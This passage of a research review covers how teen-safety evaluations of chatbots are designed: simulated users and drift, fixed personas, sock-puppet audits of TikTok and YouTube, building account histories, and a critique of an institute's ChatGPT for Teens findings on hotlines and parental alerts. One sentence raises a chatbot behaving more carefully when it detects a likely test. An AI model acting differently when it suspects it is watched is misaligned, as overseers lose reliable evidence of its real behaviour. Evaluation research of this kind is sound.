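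The product can be safer or less safe than the API, so a tester can't treat API results as a worst case. Testers can avoid this problem by connecting the simulated user to the product itself. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a language model posing as a child talked to 11 apps, and 47% of the 1,144 conversations got a failing grade. KORA used the same scenario generator, simulated child and judge as in its tests of models, but ran the conversations through each app's own interface. The result is close to the "nearly half" that Herlin reports for models, but the two tests cover different sets of systems. To find out what the apps' safeguards add, KORA would have to compare each app with the model inside it.

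KORA left the apps in their default mode and set up a child's profile only if sign-up required one. Some of its conversations may therefore show how an app treats a child it has classified as an adult or not classified at all.

API experiments never run the step that identifies what kind of user is present, because the researcher decides what the model knows about the user. They can still show how much a mistake in that step would matter. In SAFE-Teen, the teen-aware prompt cut GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate from 14.0% to 9.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 62.4% to 35.5%. If a product gave the prompt only to users it had identified as teenagers and had no other safeguards, missing a teenager would raise the failure rate for that user by about four points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 27 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. How often the product would miss one depends on its age-detection software, which prompts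 sent to the model can't test.

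## How closely simulated users and manufactured histories resemble real ones

To test age detection, an evaluator needs accounts with histories, and a language model could build one by playing a teenager for weeks. The messages would have to read like a real teenager's, and the simulated teenager would have to stay consistent whichever chatbot was answering. The account itself would also have to be realistic, because the sorting step uses account age and times of use as well as topics. Most research on simulated users covers the messages and the person but not the account. The best evidence on accounts comes from audits of YouTube and TikTok, where recommendation software also learns from a user's history.

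### Whether the messages look real

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones. They summarised the task in each real conversation, such as writing a résumé for an accounts job, and had a simulated user pursue the same task with GPT-4o-mini. One simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages. The others were general-purpose models playing either "a human user" or a persona written to fit the task.

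Liu and colleagues compare whole sets of conversations on eight dimensions: message length, language, errors, what the user wants, the feedback the user gives, the emotions expressed, the personal information disclosed, and what the user seems to know. They do this instead of asking a judge whether each conversation looks real, because every message in a set can be plausible even when the users as a group are far too polite.

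In the table, a difference of zero would mean that the simulated users matched the real ones:

| User | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, task persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
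| GPT-5.2, task persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, task persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

Simulated users tended to praise the chatbot, express joy, and talk about their relationships, past and plans more than real users did. Liu and colleagues warn that such easy users can make a chatbot look better than it is. If very tidy messages lead a chatbot to treat the conversation as a likely test, it may also behave more carefully than it would with a real teenager, so a passing result may not carry over to ordinary use.

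For all three general-purpose models, the more detailed persona made the disclosure of personal information at least 28 points less realistic. A simulator given a profile that mentions ninth grade, a clarinet and divorced parents will probably bring up all three in the chat. That would be a serious problem in a test of age prediction, because the topics of a user's chats are one of the signals used. An evaluator should tell the simulator which details not to reveal, and check how often age clues appear.

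UserLM came closest to the real users on most measures, but it had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as many of the real conversations. The real users had also talked to older chatbots, which could explain some of the differences. Liu and colleagues chose conversations about a single task and left out those marked as toxic, so their results provide little evidence about how a distressed 13-year-old writes.

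### How a simulated user changes with the chatbot

Suppose an evaluator tells a language model to play a 14-year-old girl who wants to lose weight, and has her talk to two chatbots. Chatbot A asks what she likes to cook, and chatbot B asks whether she has been skipping meals. Her profile doesn't mention skipped meals, so the simulator has to make up an answer, and chatbot B's question makes "yes" a more natural one. If the simulator says yes, the two chatbots are no longer responding to the same user.

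A real girl either had or hadn't been skipping meals before she opened the app, but a language model simulating her fills in such facts during the conversation, by inferring what kind of person would be having it. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this *user drift* in *The Illusion of Intervention*.

Let L be the written profile, x the traits it leaves out, and Y the outcome. If real people are randomly assigned to chatbots, the average outcome with chatbot a is a sum over all possible values of x:

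average with a = Σ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | L)

With a simulated user, the mix of traits depends on the chatbot:

average with a = Σ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L)

The difference between two chatbots then contains an error, which Lin and colleagues call selection bias:

observed difference = true difference + selection bias

Suppose chatbots A and B both give an unsafe reply to 40% of girls who skip meals and 10% of girls who don't, so they are equally safe. If the simulator plays a girl who skips meals in 30% of its conversations with A and 60% of those with B, the overall unsafe rates will be 19% for A and 28% for B. The nine-point gap is entirely selection bias, and running more conversations would measure it more precisely but not remove it.

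To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user questions whose answers the chatbot can't have changed. They ask each one in a separate copy of the conversation, so that it can't affect the other answers. "Were you skipping meals before today?" would suit this example. The measure of drift is the *total variation distance* between the two sets of answers:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(answer | B) − P(answer | A)|

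In this example, the measure is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Even without any drift, chance keeps the measure above zero. For a yes-or-no question that divides users evenly, it would average about 0.10 with 30 conversations per chatbot and about 0.25 with five. An evaluator can estimate this baseline by comparing two batches of conversations with the same chatbot.

The proposed correction is to ask the simulated user about missing traits after conversations with both chatbots, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the profile, and rerun both conversations. In the example, about 45% of the girls would then skip meals with either chatbot, and both unsafe rates would be 23.5%. Lin and colleagues add two traits at a time and repeat the check until the distance is small enough. This makes the comparison fair, but the girls are still not necessarily representative, because the 45% comes from the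 simulator. An evaluator with survey data could set a realistic share directly.

Lin and colleagues tested six models as simulators, most of them with 100 personas and 30 trials per persona. In one experiment, the simulated people read one of two leading statements about immigration before answering a survey question. In others, they discussed a book or film with a chatbot instructed to be positive or negative about it. Before any correction, many of the simulators gave substantially different answers to control questions about traits such as race, citizenship and political party.

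The correction reduced drift steadily in the survey and many of the conversations, but it did little for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding general facts such as region, income and education sometimes made drift worse at first. Questions closely related to the experiment worked better. The measured effects shifted during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests drift had distorted the original estimates.

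Switching to a stronger simulator may not reduce drift. Lin and colleagues suggest that capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a person who fits the conversation. Two of the weaker models hardly drifted when discussing films, but one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted most in the survey, so it is far from clear that stronger models generally drift more.

These experiments all measured the simulated user's own answers, not the safety of a chatbot's replies. In a safety test, drift would affect the results by changing the messages the chatbot receives. The danger is greatest when an evaluator compares a teen account with an adult account, because the two versions of ChatGPT should reply differently from the start. SAFE-Teen's detailed scenarios leave fewer details for the simulator to generate.

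Sending both accounts the same fixed messages would eliminate drift, but it would also remove the user's reactions. If a real teenager would give up after a refusal, the simulated one should too. The traits to hold fixed are those the teenager had before the conversation began.

### Whether a fixed persona can stand in for a person

Even a simulated user with a complete and stable profile might be unrealistic, because people behave differently in different situations. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) argues that a fixed persona can't reproduce the part of this variation that is specific to the individual.

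Suppose most anxious 14-year-olds write less openly about food than about homework. A simulator can learn that pattern and apply it to any anxious 14-year-old. But one girl might be more open about food, and nothing in her profile indicates it. Harry and Feng call this individual exception Δ.

Their proof begins with the observation that a simulator's output depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise. It then makes two assumptions:

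- The persona contains no information about Δ beyond what the person's general type and demographics reveal.
- The situation in which the person appears contains no such information either.

If the persona and the situation are also independent of each other, the simulator's inputs contain no information about Δ, so the simulated behaviour can't correlate with Δ, no matter how large the model is.

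The assumption about the persona is reasonable for "a 14-year-old who plays the clarinet". It fails for a profile based on the girl's own chats about many subjects, because that profile could include the sentence "opens up about food but not about homework", which describes how she varies. Harry and Feng accept that such a persona would break the assumption. The obstacle is therefore missing information about how a person varies, and a fixed description can supply some of it.

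The assumption about situations holds if an evaluator assigns topics at random. It is much less plausible for real histories, because teenagers choose what to ask and when. A girl who asks about fasting at two in the morning reveals something about herself by her choice of topic and time, and age prediction relies on such clues.

Harry and Feng also give a limit for cases where the assumptions are only roughly true. If the persona leaks ε₁ of information about Δ and the situation leaks ε₂, and neither the simulated nor the real deviations exceed M, then:

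|covariance| ≤ 4M² × √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2)

This limit is weak. Two quantities that never exceed M can't have a covariance above M² anyway, so the limit adds nothing once the total leak reaches one-eighth of a nat, or about 0.18 bits. By comparison, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit. A persona with even modest information about how someone changes between situations could therefore fall outside the range where the limit is useful.

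The accompanying experiments are better evidence that fixed personas are too consistent. Harry and Feng used personality scores for 1,667 Reddit users, each with three posts in different forums. After correction for noise, differences between people explained about 1% of the variation in the real scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played fixed personas, differences between personas explained 91% of the variation, or 80% if the prompt also mentioned the forum.

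Harry and Feng propose an alternative that chooses an identity for each situation, such as parent or employee, before the model responds. This design has not yet shown the advantage that is possible in theory. It lowered the average to 28.5%, but a negative estimate for one trait, neuroticism, pulled that average down. It also failed to recover individual exceptions. Its average correlation with them was 0.004, compared with 0.026 for the ordinary fixed persona, and the test couldn't reliably distinguish values this small.

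Small changes in wording can matter more than the design. In a second test, Harry and Feng tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults about advertisements for a clinical trial. The fixed persona matched the direction of five of the six published effects, but it matched none with one more sentence about the advertisement's theme.

A better description of the user can make a simulated user considerably more realistic. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took a real conversation, wrote a description of the user, and ran a simulation from it. They then used the differences between the two conversations to revise the description. On a ten-point scale, the average similarity rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one revision and to 6.10 after ten. GPT-5.4 mini played both the user and the assistant and also judged the results, so the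 exact scores should be read with some caution.

Mehri and colleagues separate the user's task from the user's habits, such as how they phrase requests and respond to mistakes. An evaluator could combine one teenager's habits with a new risky request. But the method needs real conversations to learn from, and using a teenager's chats raises consent problems that an invented persona avoids.

These limits matter more for a manufactured history than for a test of how ChatGPT treats a typical 14-year-old who asks a given question. If an account's messages about math homework, friends and fasting all have the same cheerful tone for three months, the account may look unlike any real teenager's, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's software would respond to that difference.

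### How much history the social-media audits built

In many sock puppet audits, researchers train their invented accounts before measuring anything. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), for instance, had each account watch videos from one political ideology and then recorded what YouTube recommended.

The histories usually contain many videos but cover only a short period. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), six accounts trained to show an interest in gaming watched between 1,676 and 3,031 videos each over five to eight days. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair made up of a minor and an adult with the same interests. TikTok showed the minors few formal advertisements and didn't target those advertisements by interest, but unlabelled promotional videos closely matched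 the minors' interests.

This approach suits a system that learns mainly from what a user watches, because an account can play hundreds of videos in a day. It works less well for age prediction because heavier use doesn't make an account older.

Solarova and colleagues told TikTok which users were minors, so their audit tested only the treatment step. A 2025 study by Eltaher and colleagues also used stated ages and tested only that step. It found that on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, accounts with a stated age of 13 encountered harmful content significantly more often than accounts with a stated age of 18, according to *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026).

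Researchers often check that training a simulated account worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used ten accounts trained to look left-leaning, ten trained to look right-leaning and five with no history. The researchers looked at the first videos TikTok recommended to each trained account, retrained accounts whose videos didn't show the expected leaning, and excluded any that still failed.

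Dropping accounts that the platform fails to recognise is sensible in a study of what happens after TikTok has recognised someone's politics, but it would ruin a test of age prediction. If a tester trained 40 teenage accounts and dropped the 30 that ChatGPT never moved into teen mode, detection would appear to work every time, because only the ten successes would remain.

### How results changed with more history

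An account's stated age may have no visible effect until the account has some history. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) cites an earlier finding that demographic details affect YouTube's recommendations once a user has built up a watch history. A paired test on new accounts could therefore find no difference between a 13-year-old's account and a 30-year-old's, even if the platform treats them differently once they have some history.

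The effect of an action can also reverse as an account's history grows. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, had accounts watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. When an account watched videos on its chosen interests for longer, the share of matching videos rose steadily. When it "liked" them instead, the share fell at first and rose sharply only at around 1,000 videos. A tester who stopped after 500 would have concluded that liking a video makes TikTok show fewer similar ones.

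A user's viewing history can also affect different parts of one product for different lengths of time. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) gave accounts a history of 30 or 120 videos dominated by far-right news, then switched them to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whatever the length of the earlier history. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with more history.

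ChatGPT's language model and its sorting step could differ in the same way. An evaluator should therefore record results at several points, such as after one day, one week, one month and three months, instead of choosing one length in advance.

### When researchers compared invented accounts with real users

Studies using invented accounts had suggested that YouTube pushes people towards biased political videos. Studies of real viewers suggested that people's own preferences mattered more, but these studies recorded only what people watched, not what YouTube had offered them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches by giving invented accounts the viewing histories of real people.

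The viewing histories came from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. For each of 125 viewers, four accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order. One account then watched the viewer's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, and the gap was largest for the most partisan viewers.

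Audits with invented viewing habits may have missed this because some used far more extreme material than any real person watches. A test account can also be unrealistic if it asks about dieting, vaping and self-harm within its first hour.

There are signs of the same problem on TikTok. Between 53% and 66% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts were about gaming. *AutoLike* (2025) reports that researchers who analysed histories donated by 347 real users estimated that TikTok had personalised only 30% to 50% of the videos. The two measures aren't the same, but the interests of an account with only one are probably easier to infer than those of a person with several.

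Copying a history also lets researchers isolate the effect of one change. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, had an account watch 200 TikTok videos and then reproduced its viewing history on new accounts by imitating the app's network traffic. They report that TikTok's algorithm treated the copies indistinguishably. They could then compare a copy that skipped videos on a topic with one that marked them as "Not Interested", knowing that both had started from the same point.

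A chat history is harder to copy than a watch history, because a video stays the same each time an account watches it, while ChatGPT writes a new reply to every message. When the original user's messages are sent again, a later one such as "yes, the second one" may make no sense because it was answering a different reply.

### Whether the findings lasted

Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits more than three years after the first of them. Following a creator had the strongest effect on recommendations in the original audits, but watching a video did in the new tests. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were also less alike, with an average similarity of about 10%, compared with 35% in an earlier audit.

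TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the methods had changed too. One of the original audits was missing parts of its code, and another had a link to code that no longer worked. Mosnar and colleagues also found that changing the measure of similarity could lead to completely different conclusions. When they repeated some of their own tests soon afterwards, the results didn't differ significantly, so the method was stable over a short period.

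They also requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law. The viewing records were almost complete, but most accounts had no record of their likes or follows. TikTok's algorithm may therefore have ignored those actions, including the ones that seemed to have a strange effect after 1,000 videos. Anyone building a history on ChatGPT should also request the account's data and check that it includes the conversations.

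TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the audit there was impossible. Even when enough accounts remain, bans may skew the sample towards those that looked most like ordinary adults.

### Four ways to obtain a history

The table shows which of the published age signals each method can reproduce:

| Method | Account age | Times of use | Topics and conversations |
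|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing a test account | Yes | Yes, with a realistic schedule | Invented |
| Replaying a person's past use | Only if the replay is as long as the original | Only if it keeps the original timing | Real messages, new replies |
| Seeding memory | No | No | A few invented facts |
| Borrowing a real account | Yes | Yes | Real |

Ageing an account is simple but slow. Using 40 accounts for 15 minutes each a day over three months takes about 900 hours. A language model could write the messages, but keeping automated accounts running also takes work. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Mosnar and colleagues rented 100 residential internet connections, matched each account's language and time zone to its location, and checked the accounts against bot detectors. The audit took them about nine person-months, even though they started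 from published methods.

The main ethical objection to ageing accounts is that it deceives the platform. Automated accounts may break its terms of service, although Mosnar and colleagues point out that Europe's Digital Services Act permits this for research into systemic risks. That law covers large online platforms, so the exemption may not apply to every chatbot. Invented accounts expose no child's data, but any alarming messages they send could take up the time of human reviewers who handle real emergencies.

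Replaying a consenting person's past use gives much more realistic topics. The YouTube replays took about eight hours of viewing per account and more than 10,000 hours in total. A replay on ChatGPT could be much faster if the tester ignored the original timing, but the account would then lack a teenager's daily pattern of use.

Consent is also harder to obtain for chats than for videos, because a 14-year-old's messages may describe friends, parents or a teacher who never agreed to take part. The evaluator would have to replace names and remove private details without removing the clues to the user's age. A parent's permission should not be enough if the teenager objects, and the teenager should be able to withdraw before the evaluator replays the messages and so sends them to the company again.

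To seed memory, a tester tells ChatGPT to remember a few facts, such as the user's school year and hobbies, and then starts a new chat. This takes minutes and involves no real person's data. Testers can use it to check whether the model treats a request differently when it has saved memories about the user. But OpenAI doesn't list saved memories among its age signals, and seeding doesn't change how long the account has existed. Seeding alone is therefore a poor way to estimate how often the sorting step identifies teenagers.

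Of these methods, only borrowing a real account supplies all the signals at once. The main difficulty is recruitment, and volunteers may differ from other teenagers, especially if the study needs those who lied about their age. Sending risky prompts from a borrowed account would be hard to justify, because they could alarm a linked parent, lead OpenAI to close the account, or affect the replies the teenager gets later. Asking the teenager to open the settings and report the age category is much safer and doesn't require sharing a password or any conversations.

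If the provider doesn't supply test accounts, a combination of these methods is probably best. An evaluator could ask 50 teenagers with adult-registered accounts to report whether they are in teen mode, and build 50 manufactured accounts with similar ages and habits. If 35 of the real accounts but only ten of the manufactured ones were in teen mode, the manufactured histories would be missing something that the sorting step uses. If the numbers were close, the evaluator could trust the manufactured accounts more, and could then vary the topics or times of use on new ones in ways that would be impossible with real teenagers.

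## Test accounts on deployed products

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens in the app that teenagers use, so its results reflect OpenAI's filters, settings and alerts as well as the model. On 7 October 2026 it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. The same day, OpenAI disputed the methods and several of the findings. Much of the dispute is about account history. The Institute inferred that parental alerts depend on it, mainly from the lack of alerts on accounts without history.

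### How the Institute ran its tests

The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before teen mode launched and half after. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August on paid ChatGPT Plus accounts. Some belonged to invented 13-year-olds with a linked parent, and others to invented 17-year-olds without one. The second round ran from 25 August to 28 September and added free accounts, teenagers of other ages and several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT never asked a tester for proof of age. Because OpenAI was rolling out teen mode gradually, the testers checked that their accounts had it before repeating the prompts. They left most settings at their defaults and did not test voice, image generation or group chats.

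The most informative part of the assessment is a set of 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, so nobody could change the list to suit the replies. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. A panel of four experts separately rated the quality of the replies. The Institute did not calculate how often its graders agreed, which makes the quality ratings harder to interpret but matters little for checking whether a reply named a hotline.

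According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, reviewers combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and a harm in the most severe class is rated "Unacceptable" at every likelihood except the lowest. The overall rating therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails, and it could stay the same even if ChatGPT got much better at handling crises. The Institute also expects a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. OpenAI's public promises include no such figure, so ChatGPT can miss the threshold without OpenAI breaking a promise.

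Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose services it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The Institute says it has complete editorial independence, and it showed OpenAI a draft only for factual review. OpenAI's money would be more likely to soften a verdict than harden it, and this verdict was harsh. But Common Sense Media is also an advocacy group with its own views on what children should use. Fowler writes as a member of the organisation, so Fowler's article doesn't independently confirm the results.

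### What held up and what changed

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both in July, before teen mode launched, and afterward. This is good evidence that ChatGPT has this protection, but no evidence that teen mode added it. When a tester talked to ChatGPT as if it were a boyfriend, it sometimes answered in that role. It generally gave no self-harm methods or plans for restrictive eating. Free accounts registered to 13-year-olds showed no advertisements, as OpenAI had promised, although replies often recommended products with prices and links.

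On the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the linked 13-year-olds' accounts gave these results:

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
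| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Because both rounds used the same prompts, McNemar's test applies. The Institute doesn't report how many prompts changed in each direction, but the totals limit the possibilities. About 66 replies named a hotline before the launch and 46 did afterwards. That fall is significant at the 5% level if at least four prompts got a hotline both times, which is nearly certain because most suicide and self-harm prompts got one in each round. The rise in mentions of a trusted adult is significant in every possible case. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is larger because these tests treat the prompts as independent, and many came from the same conversations on a few accounts.

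Changes in hotline rates varied widely by topic. Rates fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Replies about eating disorders named no hotline in either round, but the share offering some kind of resource rose from 78% to 83%.

The clinicians judged much of the advice to be sound, and some of it better than in July. Replies were about half as long as before, which should help a distressed teenager, but their reading level rose from about eighth grade to tenth. Before the launch, virtually every reply to the 201 prompts contained a follow-up question, often a check on whether the teenager was in physical danger, but afterwards only 13% did.

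Fried reports that OpenAI says its larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both claims could be true, because real teenagers don't raise these topics in the same proportions as the test prompts. If 60% of their crisis messages were about substance use, 20% about suicide or self-harm, and 20% about depression, the Institute's rates would imply an overall rise from 33% to 51%.

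Displays would also increase if ChatGPT offered hotlines to more people who didn't need them. In the Institute's tests, it gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the clinicians thought none of them needed one. To settle the disagreement, OpenAI would have to publish, for each topic, how often ChatGPT showed a hotline when one was warranted.

### Whether teen mode caused the changes

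The Institute acknowledges that a change in the underlying model could explain the differences between the rounds. OpenAI did change the model, along with several other things. The dates below come from the assessment, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI begins to roll out a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on paid plans |
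| 13 July | First round of tests begins; OpenAI extends parental alerts to bans for violent activity |
| 6 August | Paid accounts get an updated GPT-5.6 Sol; free accounts start to get a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that week |
| 17 August | First round ends |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for Teens and revises its Model Spec |
| 25 August | Second round begins |
| 10 September | Alerts about eating disorders go live |
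| 28 September | Second round ends |

The update of 6 August is the most likely alternative explanation. OpenAI designed it to give more direct answers and leave out unhelpful detail. OpenAI also added new training for how the model responds to users it believed were under 18, including training to encourage contact with trusted people when a teenager might need support. The Institute ran its first set of tests in July and early August, so most of those replies probably came before the update, while all the replies in the second round came after it.

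The update could explain both the shorter replies and the extra mentions of trusted adults, but it less obviously explains the change in hotlines. A model that had only learned to be brief should have mentioned hotlines less often on every topic, but they nearly vanished for depression and became common for substance use. This suggests that the handling of particular topics changed, either because of the new under-18 training or because of teen mode itself.

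The Institute may already have the data to narrow down the cause of the fall. Any crisis prompts its testers sent from paid accounts between 6 and 17 August probably reached the updated model before teen mode existed. If about 23% of the replies named a hotline, the model update is the likely cause, whereas a figure of about 33% would suggest teen mode.

A better design would have included adult accounts in both rounds. The effect of teen mode could then be estimated as:

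(teen after − teen before) − (adult after − adult before)

If hotline mentions had fallen by ten points on teen accounts and eight on adult accounts, only two points of the fall would be specific to teenagers. This method assumes that everything except teen mode affects both groups equally. The August update broke that assumption by including special training for teenagers, so the result would combine the effects of the training and the launch. Evaluators can no longer collect adult replies from July, but they can still send the 201 prompts from matched teen and adult accounts on the same day to measure the difference the teen category makes now.

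Unchanged results are less vulnerable to this problem. The Institute also ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The new Model Spec tells ChatGPT not to suggest that it has personal feelings for a teenager, but most replies were functionally identical before and after the launch. When a tester said that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied in both rounds, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The model change could have hidden a benefit from teen mode only by making the replies worse by the same amount.

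The results also became outdated quickly. According to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 in ChatGPT's main chat on the day the Institute published them. The same article says OpenAI's own safety report for GPT-6 had mixed results on teen safety tests. The 74% figure describes the September product, and an evaluator would have to repeat the tests to know whether it still holds.

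### The missing parental alerts

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history. They gave each account a teenager's age and linked it to a parent's account before sending the first message. They split the accounts evenly among four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17, whose stories involved suicide, self-harm, restrictive eating and purging. Each conversation became explicit within the first few exchanges and lasted a set time: under five minutes, 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or, for two of the teenagers, an hour. None of the conversations produced an alert.

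Alerts did arrive during the main tests. Before the launch, the testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked 13-year-old's account. Of these, 541 warranted a crisis resource, and the testers received two alerts. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another linked 13-year-old's account, of which 251 warranted a resource, and received two more alerts. The Institute inferred that alerts depend on accumulated history, not on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for months only for homework might be no better protected than a new user when she first discloses a crisis.

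ABC News reports that OpenAI objected that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. In Fried's narrower version, the objection applies only to much of the alert testing. This version is more plausible, because the two accounts that received alerts supplied 1,440 of the prompts, and most of those must have come long after linking. A delay in activating the controls also would not obviously affect whether a reply names a hotline.

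OpenAI told the Institute about the three-hour linking delay only when it reviewed the draft. Parents who linked accounts in September had no way to know about the delay either. OpenAI now tells parents to allow "up to a few hours".

The Institute then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stood by its conclusion, and Fowler writes that failures continued "well beyond that window". The number of accounts in each group is missing. It also matters what the testers measured. If a tester linked an account at noon, finished the conversation by one o'clock and left the accounts linked until evening, the account would have been linked for more than three hours, but the system might never have been able to send an alert about anything in the conversation.

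The schedule of conversations implies about 18 accounts, if each conversation had its own. None produced an alert, so the 95% upper limit on the share of accounts that would produce an alert is 15%. If only nine of them had been linked for long enough, the limit is 28%. The result for hour-long conversations comes from two accounts, which gives a limit of 78%.

OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but didn't switch them on until 10 September, so no account could have triggered one in the first 16 days of the second round. Half of the invented teenagers had eating disorders, and their conversations from before 10 September should not count towards the limit for that kind of alert.

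### Whether account history explains the alerts

Luck alone is unlikely to explain why only the long-running accounts received alerts. If two accounts out of 20 had produced alerts at random, the chance that they would be the two long-running ones is 1 in 190. But those two accounts differed from the new ones in several ways:

| | New accounts | Accounts that received alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | More than a dozen | Two |
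| Subscription | Free | Paid |
| Crisis testing | Up to an hour | Hundreds of prompts, over weeks |
| Time since linking | Under three hours for some | Presumably days or weeks |
| Alerts | None | Four |

Some of the Institute's own dates fit poorly with the idea that alerts require weeks of crisis history. One alert before the launch arrived three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure. If that was the first on the account, the account had only three hours of crisis history. After the launch, the alert about self-harm came from testing on 28 August, three days after the second round began. The alert about disordered eating came from testing on 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched that feature on.

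The Institute says that weeks of testing preceded the second round's alerts, so the account may have been older than the round itself. But a delay until linking finished, or until OpenAI released a feature, would fit the dates at least as well.

The difference could also arise without any role for history, because each long-running account sent more prompts and so had more chances to trigger an alert. The two long-running accounts produced four alerts from 792 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, or about one in 200. Suppose every such prompt has that same chance of triggering an alert, whatever came before it. If 18 new accounts sent 20 such prompts each, the chance of no alerts would be 0.995^360, or about 16%. With only nine accounts linked for long enough, it would be about 41%. The true chance of a first alert is probably higher than one in 200, because OpenAI may hold back repeat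 alerts about the same concern, and a higher chance would lower both percentages.

An account's history could affect whether reviewers judge a concern serious enough for an alert. A reviewer who could see weeks of similar conversations might be more confident than one who saw a single chat, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of an account reviewers see. The subscription might also affect alerts, since free and paid accounts ran different models, although a system separate from those models may detect the concerns.

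An evaluator could separate these explanations by running the same crisis conversation on four groups of paid accounts:

| Group | History before the conversation | Time since linking |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | One hour |
| B | None | Two days |
| C | A month of homework and games | A month |
| D | A month that includes earlier crisis conversations | A month |

If the linking delay explains everything, only group A should receive no alerts. If the system needs any kind of history, groups A and B should both receive none. If it needs a history of crises, only group D should receive alerts. If each prompt has a small, constant chance of triggering an alert, groups B, C and D should have the same low alert rate. Group C represents the teenager the Institute is most worried about, and the Institute hasn't tested an account like that. A fifth group, the same as group B but with free accounts,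 would show whether the subscription matters.

If none of the 20 accounts in a group triggered an alert, the upper limit on the alert rate would be 14%. The testers should watch the parents' messages for at least a week, because one of the alerts before the launch took three days to arrive. They should also record which point in the conversation triggered each alert, because the alerts don't show this.

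A hundred invented crises would burden OpenAI's reviewers, so the evaluator should agree on the plan with the company first. OpenAI could keep the reviewers from knowing which accounts are in the test. As a much easier first step, the Institute could also publish when it linked each account, when each conversation began and when each alert arrived.

Even if the linking delay explains every missing alert, two of the Institute's criticisms would remain. Teenagers without a linked parent get no alerts, and the alerts parents receive don't state when the conversation took place. The Institute also says that in AI mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. It accepts that a product as large as ChatGPT may reasonably work differently.

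### The accounts registered to 19-year-olds

In the test of age prediction, the testers spread about 1,000 prompts over seven days and more than 160 new chats. They raised typical teenage topics and mentioned needing a parent's permission or a lift, and some wrote outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took this into account, but none of the accounts moved into teen mode.

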